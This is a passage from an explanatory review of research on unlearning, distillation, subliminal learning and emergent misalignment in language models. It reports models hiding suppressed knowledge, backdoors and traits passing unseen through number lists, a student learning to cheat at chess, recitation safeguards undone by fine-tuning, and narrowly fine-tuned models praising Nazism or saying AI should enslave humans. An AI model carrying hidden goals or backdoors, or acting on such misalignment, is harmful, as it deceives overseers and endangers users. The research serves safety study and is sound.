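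The surest way to remove knowledge from a model is to delete the relevant examples from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, call this the gold standard because it gives the desired behavior by definition. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call a model trained on the filtered data an oracle. This model is also the ideal control, because it never had the knowledge. But retraining a large language model for every deletion request would cost far too much, so developers fine-tune the model they already have.

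Most methods use a forget set of examples to remove and a retain set of examples to preserve. The basic loss is

L = L_retain − λ · L_forget

Both terms measure prediction error, and λ sets the weight on forgetting. Lowering L improves predictions on the retain set and worsens them on the forget set. Because L_forget has no upper limit, training for too long ruins the model. Negative preference optimization, a popular variant, therefore makes smaller forgetting updates as the forgotten text becomes less likely.

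Many of these losses depend only on outputs, and so do most tests of whether unlearning worked. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that the model recites the forgotten text. Their method stops once there are enough positions in that text where the original next token no longer dominates the main alternatives. If the original token's probability is at most 0.5 at 90 of the 100 positions in a passage, the chance that the model recites the whole passage is at most 0.5^90, or less than one in 10^27. But the bound applies only to the weights that the method returns, and further training can break it.

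### Matching a model that never saw Korean

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when unlearning succeeds almost perfectly, judged by the model's outputs. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean. They also trained an oracle with the same architecture on the English text alone.

Next, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two models' probabilities match for every possible next token. It fell almost to zero. On Korean text, the bilingual model now made the same poor predictions as a model that had never seen the language. They also trained a third model to copy the oracle in the same way, but started it from random weights.

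All three models now gave nearly the same outputs. Lee and colleagues then trained each of them on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

The arithmetic version had the same result. The first model trained on equations and word problems covering all four operations, along with ordinary English text. The oracle trained on extra English text instead of multiplication and division. After learning to copy the oracle's outputs, the first model relearned multiplication and division quickly, while the oracle and the randomly initialized student took much longer to learn them.

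The first model's advantage must have come from what its weights still encoded, rather than from any Korean carried by the small remaining differences between its outputs and the oracle's. The student also matched the oracle only approximately, and it had no head start.

This is the closest thing in language models to the three-weight models A and B, although Lee and colleagues matched outputs on only two kinds of text, not on every possible input. An unusual prompt might still have drawn some Korean out of the first model. The knowledge had also shaped the model's outputs for a long time before it was suppressed, since half of the training text was Korean. As with the password-locked models, later training only had to restore a route that had already worked, and a goal that had never affected an answer might lack such a route.

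Lee and colleagues found that models relearned similarly fast after three standard unlearning methods that do not need an oracle. Distilling the unlearned models into fresh networks made relearning considerably slower, as the next section explains.

### Forgotten pictures

Training a model on Korean partly teaches it Korean, so only the comparison with the oracle shows what knowledge was already there. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the later training contains none of the forgotten material. Their image classifiers were small enough to retrain from scratch, which gave them an exact control.

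The main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures, chosen because they were unusual. A classifier recognizes a typical airplane picture whether or not it was trained on it, so forgetting typical pictures would be hard to measure. A model retrained without these 500 classified slightly under half of them correctly.

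Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50 percent, about the same as the retrained control's. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 percent, while the control's barely changed. When the forget set came from all ten classes, the control's accuracy was much lower and again barely changed, but many unlearned models still recovered almost completely.

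This recovery passes two of the tests for surfacing, because the training data lacked the forgotten pictures and the control gained nothing from the same training. The recovery was somewhat weaker with new pictures in place of the retained ones, so returning to the original training data seems to help.

The best predictor of recovery was how far unlearning had moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original weights and the unlearned ones:

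distance = √( Σi (θi,unlearned − θi,original)² )

Methods that barely moved the weights were the easiest to reverse. These included circuit breaking and a method that pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's. Methods that also penalized large weights moved the weights further and were harder to reverse. But distance isn't a general test of how hard unlearning is to reverse, because reordering a network's hidden units also moves its weights a long way without changing what the network computes. The measure works here because the methods compared were not designed to increase distance in this way.

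### Why unrelated data can restore knowledge

An invented example shows one way that fine-tuning on other data can bring back unlearned knowledge. Suppose a network detects two patterns, and a single weight w scales the evidence for both. The score is 4w − 3 for the pattern to keep and 4w − 3.5 for the one to forget, and the network reports a pattern if its score is above zero. At w = 1, the scores are 1 and 0.5, so it reports both. Unlearning lowers w to 0.8, which gives scores of 0.2 and −0.3. The network still reports the first pattern, but less confidently, so its loss on that pattern is higher than before. Fine-tuning on the first pattern alone reduces this loss by raising w. At w = 0.9, the scores are 0.6 and 0.1, so the network reports the second pattern again, although no fine-tuning example contained it.

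In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of reversal in two-layer networks small enough to read weight by weight. The networks learned logical formulas such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". Each group of inputs, called a clause, leaves a visible pattern in the weights. The researchers tried three ways of erasing one clause, then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 passes through the data. They counted a clause as recovered when the network again detected it in 80 percent of the cases where it held.

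| How the clause was erased | Passes to recover, training on the erased clause | Passes to recover, training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the clause | 7 | 37, but 54% of networks never recovered |
| Subtracting the weight change that strengthens the clause | 10 | 14, but 17% never recovered |
| Distilling a new network on the other clauses | 17 | No network recovered |

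After the first two methods, the weights still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. Kodama and colleagues then tested whether the unrelated training had restored the clause by chance or by reversing the erasure. On average, between 96 and 100 percent of the change in each neuron's weights during fine-tuning lay along the line of the change during erasure. With four inputs to a clause, a random change would average only about 42 percent. The training was therefore undoing the erasure, much as in the example with w.

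The distilled networks are harder to interpret. They failed to recover the clause even from a mixture of examples that included it, so part of their resistance may be a general difficulty in learning.

In language models, the form of the unrelated text appears to matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a Llama model unlearn ten of the authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The first contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second contained questions worded almost identically to the test, but asking for the full names of authors the model had not been made to forget.

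The second dataset brought back more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few updates on the second dataset restored names that the first never restored, even though only the first contains the forgotten names. An invented name can't be worked out from other people's names, so the model must still have had it in its weights.

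The earlier formula for a gradient step may explain why wording matters. Yoon and colleagues found that questions with the same form produced similar internal activations and gradients, so training on one changed the answer to another. They also revisited earlier experiments that had attributed recovery to a shared topic, and found that with equal amounts of training, "lorem ipsum" filler text restored Harry Potter trivia about as well as passages about Harry Potter did. As a remedy, they paraphrased the forget set into many forms before unlearning, and later training on harmless data then restored the knowledge much less often.

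### Recovery by rounding

Some unlearned models recover lost knowledge without any further training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied standard unlearning methods to models that had learned either news articles or the Harry Potter novels. At full precision, methods designed to preserve other abilities left an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to remove. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83 percent, while rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

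The results for one method on the novels include two scores. The recitation score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and the other measures knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

| Model | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 4 bits | Kept knowledge, full precision | Kept knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
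| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |

At full precision, the unlearned model recited the Harry Potter novels no better than the retrained control. Rounding the weights brought back most of the recitation in the unlearned model but produced none in the control. Since rounding adds no information about the novels, the text must have remained in the unlearned model's weights.

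Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. If the largest weight in a group is 200, 4-bit rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of 25. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 30 to 27. Both values round to 25, so the change vanishes. With 8 bits, the multiples are about 1.6 apart, so 30 and 27 round to different values. To protect the model's other abilities, unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, so many of its changes are small enough for 4-bit rounding to erase.

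Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a somewhat different explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They found that forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, so a small change to the weights in many directions could undo it. Both accounts may be partly right, but the table favors the first. After rounding, the unlearned model's score for kept knowledge rose to almost exactly the score of the rounded original. Rounding both models to nearly the same weights would produce that result, but a change in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to.

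Either explanation suggests making changes that rounding can't erase. Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, concentrates the unlearning in a low-rank adapter and reports less leakage of the forgotten data at 4 bits. Wang, Deng and colleagues simulate the rounding during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. When they applied this to one unlearning method on news articles, the 4-bit score for knowledge the model was meant to forget fell from 50.1 to 28.3, below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues measured in a retrained model. But the model also lost much of the knowledge it was meant to keep, scoring 32.8 on it compared with 46.5 for the retrained model.

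Passing a rounding test doesn't show that knowledge is gone. Rounding did not restore the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, but fine-tuning on retained pictures restored them almost completely.

### Books nobody planted

In the experiments so far, researchers usually chose what a model learned and then hid it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found dormant knowledge that came from ordinary pretraining. They studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, commercial-scale models whose developers had trained them not to recite copyrighted books.

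The researchers cut novels and other books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had a model summarize the plot of each. They fine-tuned the three models to expand these summaries into the full excerpts, a task that a company selling a writing assistant might well choose. They then tested the models on summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, generating 100 answers to each summary. Finally, they measured the share of a book's words that appeared in at least one answer as part of a run of five or more matching words.

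Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7 percent of a book, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. They reproduced an average of 49 percent of a book, and 85 to 90 percent of some books. The longest match exceeded 460 words.

The averages make the recitation sound more fluent than it usually was. About three quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and runs of more than 50 words made up roughly 3 percent of the text. Pooling 100 answers also raises coverage above that of any single answer. But some books did appear in long stretches. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman, in runs of more than 50 words.

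No version of GPT-4o trained without these books was available, so Liu and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the pretraining data, produced about as much recitation as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Machine-written stories taught the model the same task of expanding summaries but produced almost no long matches, so practice at that task can't explain the recitation. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on text from pretraining restores the model's access to what it stored then. Similarly, the image classifiers recovered best when they were retrained on their original pictures.

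Because Llama-3.1-405B is an open model, they could follow the same knowledge through three stages of training. On the books they tested, the base model's coverage reached 92 percent, with runs of up to 2,680 words. Coverage was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent in the version Meta trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised it to between 50 and 80 percent. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English. *Memorization* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning undoes the safeguards against recitation in Llama 3.1, and that changing only a tiny fraction of the weights, mostly in the lower layers, is enough to do this.

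The books' text was dormant only on ordinary requests. Other researchers had already extracted long passages from commercial models by supplying a book's opening words or using prompts designed to get around safeguards. Still, this is the strongest evidence that dormant structure isn't just a product of the laboratory, because ordinary pretraining stored the books, ordinary safety training suppressed them, and a plausible commercial use brought them back.

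### Forgetting that lasts

Some unlearning resists recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues built methods that move the weights far from their original values. One adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted later fine-tuning far better than existing methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

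*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes a similar approach, repeatedly mixing the weights with random ones:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ + α · θ_random

With α at 0.1, twenty rounds of mixing leave about 12 percent of the original weights, not counting what training adds between rounds. Each further round destroys more of the old network and leaves more to be learned again, until the process amounts to starting over.

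*Erase or Hide?* (2025) varies the strength of a term that discourages superficial forgetting, and shows how narrow the useful range can be. At 0.0001, the model was highly vulnerable to attempts to recover the unlearned knowledge. At 0.001, it was less vulnerable. At 0.01, accuracy on unseen questions had begun to fall, and at 1 the model also did worse on the material it was supposed to retain.

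The speed of recovery can be misleading without a control. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, made an image generator unlearn parachutes, then restored the concept with a low-rank adapter trained on a few pictures. They call such quickly reversed cases short-term forgetting. But people routinely use such adapters to teach image generators new concepts, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

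Filtering the data before pretraining leaves no hidden remnants because the model never learns the material, which is why the oracles and retrained controls in these experiments do not rebound. It is also the most demanding option. Lee and colleagues point out that a developer would have to label the entire pretraining dataset, whereas their unlearning methods needed labels for less than 0.01 percent of it. Even a book is hard to filter out completely, because deleting its file can leave copies of its passages elsewhere in the data. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages that models had recited, and found about 87 percent of those over 150 words, many in slightly altered form.

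Filtering a subject out of training data is harder than filtering out a book. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the line between forbidden and permitted knowledge is difficult to draw, and that a language model can infer things that don't appear in any training document. Filtering and unlearning also require someone to specify what to remove. This is easy for Korean or Harry Potter, but to assemble the forget set for a suspected goal, someone would first have to know what the goal was and which training examples had produced it.

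## What distillation passes on and what it leaves behind

Unlearning often changes a model's answers but leaves much of the underlying structure in its weights. One remedy is to distill the unlearned model into a new network, which learns from the model's answers without copying its weights. The result suggests that distillation leaves hidden structure behind. But distillation can also pass on hidden structure that nobody can see in the training data. In one set of experiments, a student model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls.

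### Unlearn, then distill

Lee and colleagues call the first method Unlearn-and-Distill. They applied three unlearning methods to their English-Korean model and their arithmetic model. One uses the basic loss from the previous section. Another, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on material it is meant to forget. The third, RMU, pushes the internal activations for such material in a random direction. Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network with the same architecture.

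When Lee and colleagues trained these students on the forgotten material, the students relearned it much more slowly than their teachers did. Some were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The arithmetic model unlearned with RMU had the weakest results. It still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems and only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems. With MaxEnt, the figures were 1.3 and 80 percent. A student can copy whatever still shows in its teacher's outputs, so distillation works best after thorough unlearning.

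Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper variant, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random weights like those of a new network, α sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β scales the noise. The damaged copy is called the student. With α = 0 it is identical to the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random network. The student then trains with the unlearned model as its teacher until it regains 95 percent of its performance on the retained tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once.

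The three-weight model A suggests why this might work. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, its inert weight of 5 shrinks to about 2. Distillation restores weights that the teacher's outputs depend on, but it doesn't push this one back up, because model A outputs 0 whatever that weight is. The remaining 2 could still affect outputs later, which is why more damage gives more protection.

Raising α made relearning slower and the repair take longer. Even α = 0.2 helped noticeably in the language experiment, but in the arithmetic experiment α had to be at least 0.55. The noise scale β mattered less, and shrinking the weights alone also worked. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much compute.

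The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model. Lee and colleagues made it unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise. This slowed relearning in every configuration, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88 percent. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original pretraining data.

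### Owls in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect that seems to contradict this. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every answer that didn't fit a strict number format, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The resulting student preferred owls much more strongly than before, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. They named this effect subliminal learning.

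*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to a Nature Asia press release on the study, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers mentioned the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time. Students whose teacher had no favorite mentioned the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers alone can't explain the difference.

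Misalignment passed to students in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect the next section covers. Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from this teacher's outputs, but its student still gave harmful answers. In another experiment, they trained a student on a misaligned teacher's worked math solutions, keeping only correct ones whose reasoning looked aligned. This student became misaligned too, while students of aligned teachers did not.

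Cloud and colleagues searched the data for the trait by using language models as classifiers, by showing examples to a model in its prompt, and by reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably detected it. A student based on Qwen2.5 also failed to pick up the preference from numbers written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher. If the numbers had contained a generally meaningful hint about owls, a different model should have been able to use it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The Nature paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), therefore limits its claim to teachers and students whose base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

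### Why the student moves toward its teacher

For small weight changes, a short calculation explains this dependence on the base model. The student starts with weights θ0, and the teacher has weights θ0 + εD, where D is the direction in which training moved the teacher's weights and ε is a small number. Let J be the derivative of the outputs on the distillation inputs with respect to the weights. It has a row for every output on every input and a column for every weight.

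The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about ε·JD. If the loss is half the squared difference, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

Δθ ≈ ηε · JᵀJD

The inner product of this step with D measures how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

D · Δθ ≈ ηε · DᵀJᵀJD = ηε · |JD|²

Because a squared length is never negative, a small enough step moves the student toward the teacher unless JD is zero, in which case the student doesn't move, to this order of approximation. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the inputs. The usual loss for matching probabilities puts a weighting matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the inner product still can't be negative.

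If the teacher took one small training step on its own task, D points in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss on that task. A student that moves partly along D therefore lowers the same loss, even if it never sees the task. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a student that shares the teacher's initialization and takes one sufficiently small step on any output from the teacher.

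A small network illustrates the role of initialization. It computes a hidden number h = w·x, a task output c·h and a spare output u·h, with w = 1, c = 2 and u = 3. For x = 1, the outputs are 2 and 3. Training on the task raises the teacher's w to 1.1, which changes its outputs to 2.2 and 3.3. A student with the original weights then learns to match only the teacher's spare output, changing only w. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step raises the student's w to 1.045 and its task output to 2.09, although it was never trained on the task. In a student with c = −2, the same step would move the task output from −2 to −2.09, away from the teacher's 2.2.

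A step of JᵀJD doesn't usually point exactly along D, because it exaggerates the changes the outputs are most sensitive to. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) tests this with a teacher whose trait is a known vector added to its activations. A single step recovers a distorted version of the vector, and correcting for the outputs' sensitivity brings it much closer to the original. Students trained only on sampled tokens also get a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities, which is one reason they need so much data.

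### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the same idea on a classifier of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare ones. The teacher learns to recognize digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same initialization as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student never trains on a digit or a digit label, but it recognized 55 percent of digits on average, with a range of 26 to 76 percent across runs. Guessing would get about 10 percent.

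The spare outputs carry information because they share hidden layers with the digit outputs. In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured 75 percent accuracy with a shared initialization and 9.5 percent with a different one. When they froze the shared layers and trained only the weights of the spare outputs, accuracy was 8.4 percent.

The calculation above covers one step from the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps also move in the right direction. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the direction of each distillation step with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but the similarity was positive on 78 percent of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped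 with digits, final accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well. This slight but persistent alignment therefore accounts for almost all of the transfer.

JD also depends on the distillation inputs. In the digit experiments by Li and colleagues, training on noise images transferred more than training on real digits, and some very uniform inputs failed. They also found that the kind of prompt mattered in a Qwen model, where a preference for cats rose from 3 percent to 91 percent in a student trained on answers to number prompts, but only to 34 percent in one trained on answers to medical questions.

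### What carries a trait between language models

In the owl experiment, the teacher and the student begin with identical weights, and only their instructions differ. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations. This is roughly equivalent to a small change in its weights, which helps extend the argument to this case. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers nearly eliminated the transfer, even though the instruction was still there. The student learned a closely aligned vector, and undoing the student's change along that vector removed over half of the acquired behavior. Traits whose vectors couldn't produce the behavior directly, such as a preference for giraffes, generally didn't transfer.

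Random quirks in the weights seem to link the trait to the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the transfer relied on meaningful associations, such as the number nine with cats' nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, though the abstract on the conference website gives 2.7 and 1.8. A student from the same base model as the teacher shares these accidental links, while a different model would have its own.

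Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about what students learn. In Hadley and Gultepe's models, students learned to imitate a vector only if one had been added to their teacher. Students whose teacher had been given an instruction instead acquired the preference without a matching vector. The two research teams used different models and computed their comparison vectors differently, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

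Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaks at an intermediate adapter size and disappears when fine-tuning changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also failed to produce it with full fine-tuning. But a LessWrong post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports producing it with adapters of every size and with full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced it with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, in a model of 160 million weights. The effect therefore doesn't require adapters, but it depends heavily on the training settings.

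The acquired trait can be dormant on many prompts. Nief and colleagues trained one student on number lists, with Qwen's default system prompt at the start of each conversation. When they tested it with that prompt, it answered "wolf" 50 percent of the time. Without any system prompt, the rate was 13 percent, close to the original 9 percent. An evaluator who left out the prompt could easily conclude that nothing had transferred.

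### How much initialization matters

The theorem shows that a shared initialization is sufficient for transfer in the first small step, but not that it is necessary. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that transfer between digit classifiers doesn't require closely matched initial weights. In their experiments, it depended on whether the two networks had compatible output layers. The student with c = −2 in the small example fails because its output layer is incompatible with the teacher's.

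Tang and colleagues tested many combinations of teacher and student language models. A student passed if it preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. In the Pythia family of small open models, 97 percent of students based on the same model as their teacher passed, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student differed in both initialization and the order of their pretraining data, 19 percent passed, and their median gain was only 0.8 points. Preferences sometimes transferred even between different architectures. But the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

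Transfer between different models was much more common when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text, working for 26 of 30 pairs. But part of the signal is visible in those probabilities, because the teacher gives animal words a higher probability even where none appears in the text. Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the loss in a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. This sharply reduced transfer within the same model, and almost none remained from a 160-million-weight teacher to a 410-million-weight student.

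### Skills and backdoors

A prompt can easily bring out a preference for an animal, so a student might acquire one just by becoming more inclined toward something it already knows. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a skill that no language model could have learned from its pretraining data: predicting the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. Their teacher learned this from 50,000 examples, then continued lists of words and answered everyday requests. They removed all digits and task-related words from its responses.

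The student's predictions accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's and 27 percent for the best linear formula. The student had learned something about the network from unrelated text, so distillation taught it a skill rather than bringing out one it already had. The result depended on training with the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens. A student trained only on the sampled text learned the answer format but could not predict the outputs.

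The same group gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on its number lists answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a female name from the teacher's training data and on none of the prompts with a male name. The distillation data contained no names or French. Training on the sampled numbers alone also passed on the backdoor, but it took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate never rose above 17 percent.

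In another experiment, researchers steered a teacher to cheat at chess, then trained a student on the teacher's numbers. The student's rate of attempted cheating rose from 11 to 58 percent. But transfer between model families failed again. A student based on Nemotron, a different open model, got no better at counting letters when trained with a Qwen teacher that was good at it, although the student learned the skill easily through direct training.

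The French backdoor changed the teacher's probabilities for the next number, so it wasn't strictly inert on the number prompts, even though a person reading the number lists would have seen no sign of it.

### Imitating outputs and copying weights

The two findings are consistent because the experiments differ in what the teacher's outputs contain and in which weights the student starts from. In Unlearn-and-Distill, the teacher's outputs on Korean contain little useful Korean. The student also starts from random weights, so any trace of Korean in those outputs is unlikely to push it toward the teacher's old knowledge. In the owl experiment, the trait changes the probabilities of the numbers the teacher generates, and the student starts from the same base model as its teacher.

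| Method | Student starts from | What it receives | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn-and-Distill | Random weights | Outputs with little sign of the unlearned skill | The student relearns the skill slowly |
| Owl numbers | The teacher's base model | Numbers shifted by the trait | The student acquires the trait |
| Owl numbers, different base model | Another model's weights | The same shifted numbers | Weak or no transfer |
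| Continued training or quantization | The old model's own weights | The weights themselves | Hidden structure stays unless the change destroys it |

The bilingual model that learned to copy an oracle kept its Korean because it started from its own old weights.

The derivation of subliminal learning suggests that a student won't pick up every hidden goal from its teacher's outputs. Where JD = 0, those outputs contain no first-order signal about D, so subliminal learning doesn't show that wholly inert structure passes to a student through them. This is an inference from the mathematics, and no experiment has tested it with a goal in a language model.

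The three-weight models provide an exact example. Models A and B both output 0 on every input, so if B is trained to imitate A, the loss is zero and B never changes or acquires A's 5. The conclusion also holds when the teacher has a visible trait alongside an inert one. If D is the sum of a visible part V and an inert part I, with JI = 0, the student's first step is about ηε·JᵀJV, which has zero inner product with I.

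For structure that is inert on every possible input, the conclusion doesn't require small changes or a particular initialization. A teacher with the structure gives its students data statistically identical to the data from a teacher without it. If the hospital's model meets this condition, a new network distilled from it is no more likely to favor the manufacturer than one distilled from the innocent model.

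The condition is very strict, however, because it concerns exact probabilities. A goal that never visibly changes an answer could still make one number slightly more likely than another, and a student with the same base model could then learn the goal from enough data.

Copying a model's weights passes on any dormant structure in them, whether or not it shows in the outputs. Someone who continues training the hospital's model therefore starts with the goal already in place. Pruning also begins with the original weights, but what survives depends on how the method chooses which weights to delete. A method that removes the smallest weights would keep model A's weight of 5, while one that removes weights with no effect on the output would delete it.

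Developers often start a student model from weights derived from its teacher, then train it to imitate the teacher. Kitkana and Arora note that distillation often works better this way. Calling a model "distilled" therefore doesn't show whether it started from new weights. The Nature paper recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data come from, as well as how the models behave.

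Files saved for continued training can contain optimizer state as well as weights. The Adam optimizer, for example, stores a running average of recent gradients, which affects the next updates. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, found that this average can carry a teacher's influence forward after the teacher's data are gone. When Xu continued training a Qwen model in three different ways from the same stored difference, the effect on the trait was negative in one case, close to zero in another and positive in the third.

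## Broad misconduct after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on insecure code made the teacher in the number-list experiments misaligned. This effect is the closest evidence so far on dormant dispositions and goals, because narrow training changes the model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, the user asked for ordinary help, and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new coding requests. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans.

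The team first reported this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. The selected questions make the behavior look more common than it is. The rate was only 6 percent on a wider set of 48 questions, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

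Betley and colleagues compared fine-tuning on insecure code with three other kinds of fine-tuning. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained to stop refusing harmful requests, although they complied with such requests more often than the insecure-code models did. The third group trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so the researchers suggest that broad misalignment depends on the intent the answers imply, and not only on the code.

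This last control is weaker than it first seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put the evaluation questions into prompts about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code openly requested for a class then gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o, the classroom version produced a rate of only 0.3 percent. Nadaf found that the classroom version did not lower the misalignment rate in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The rate was 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the classroom version.

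### A character from the pretraining data

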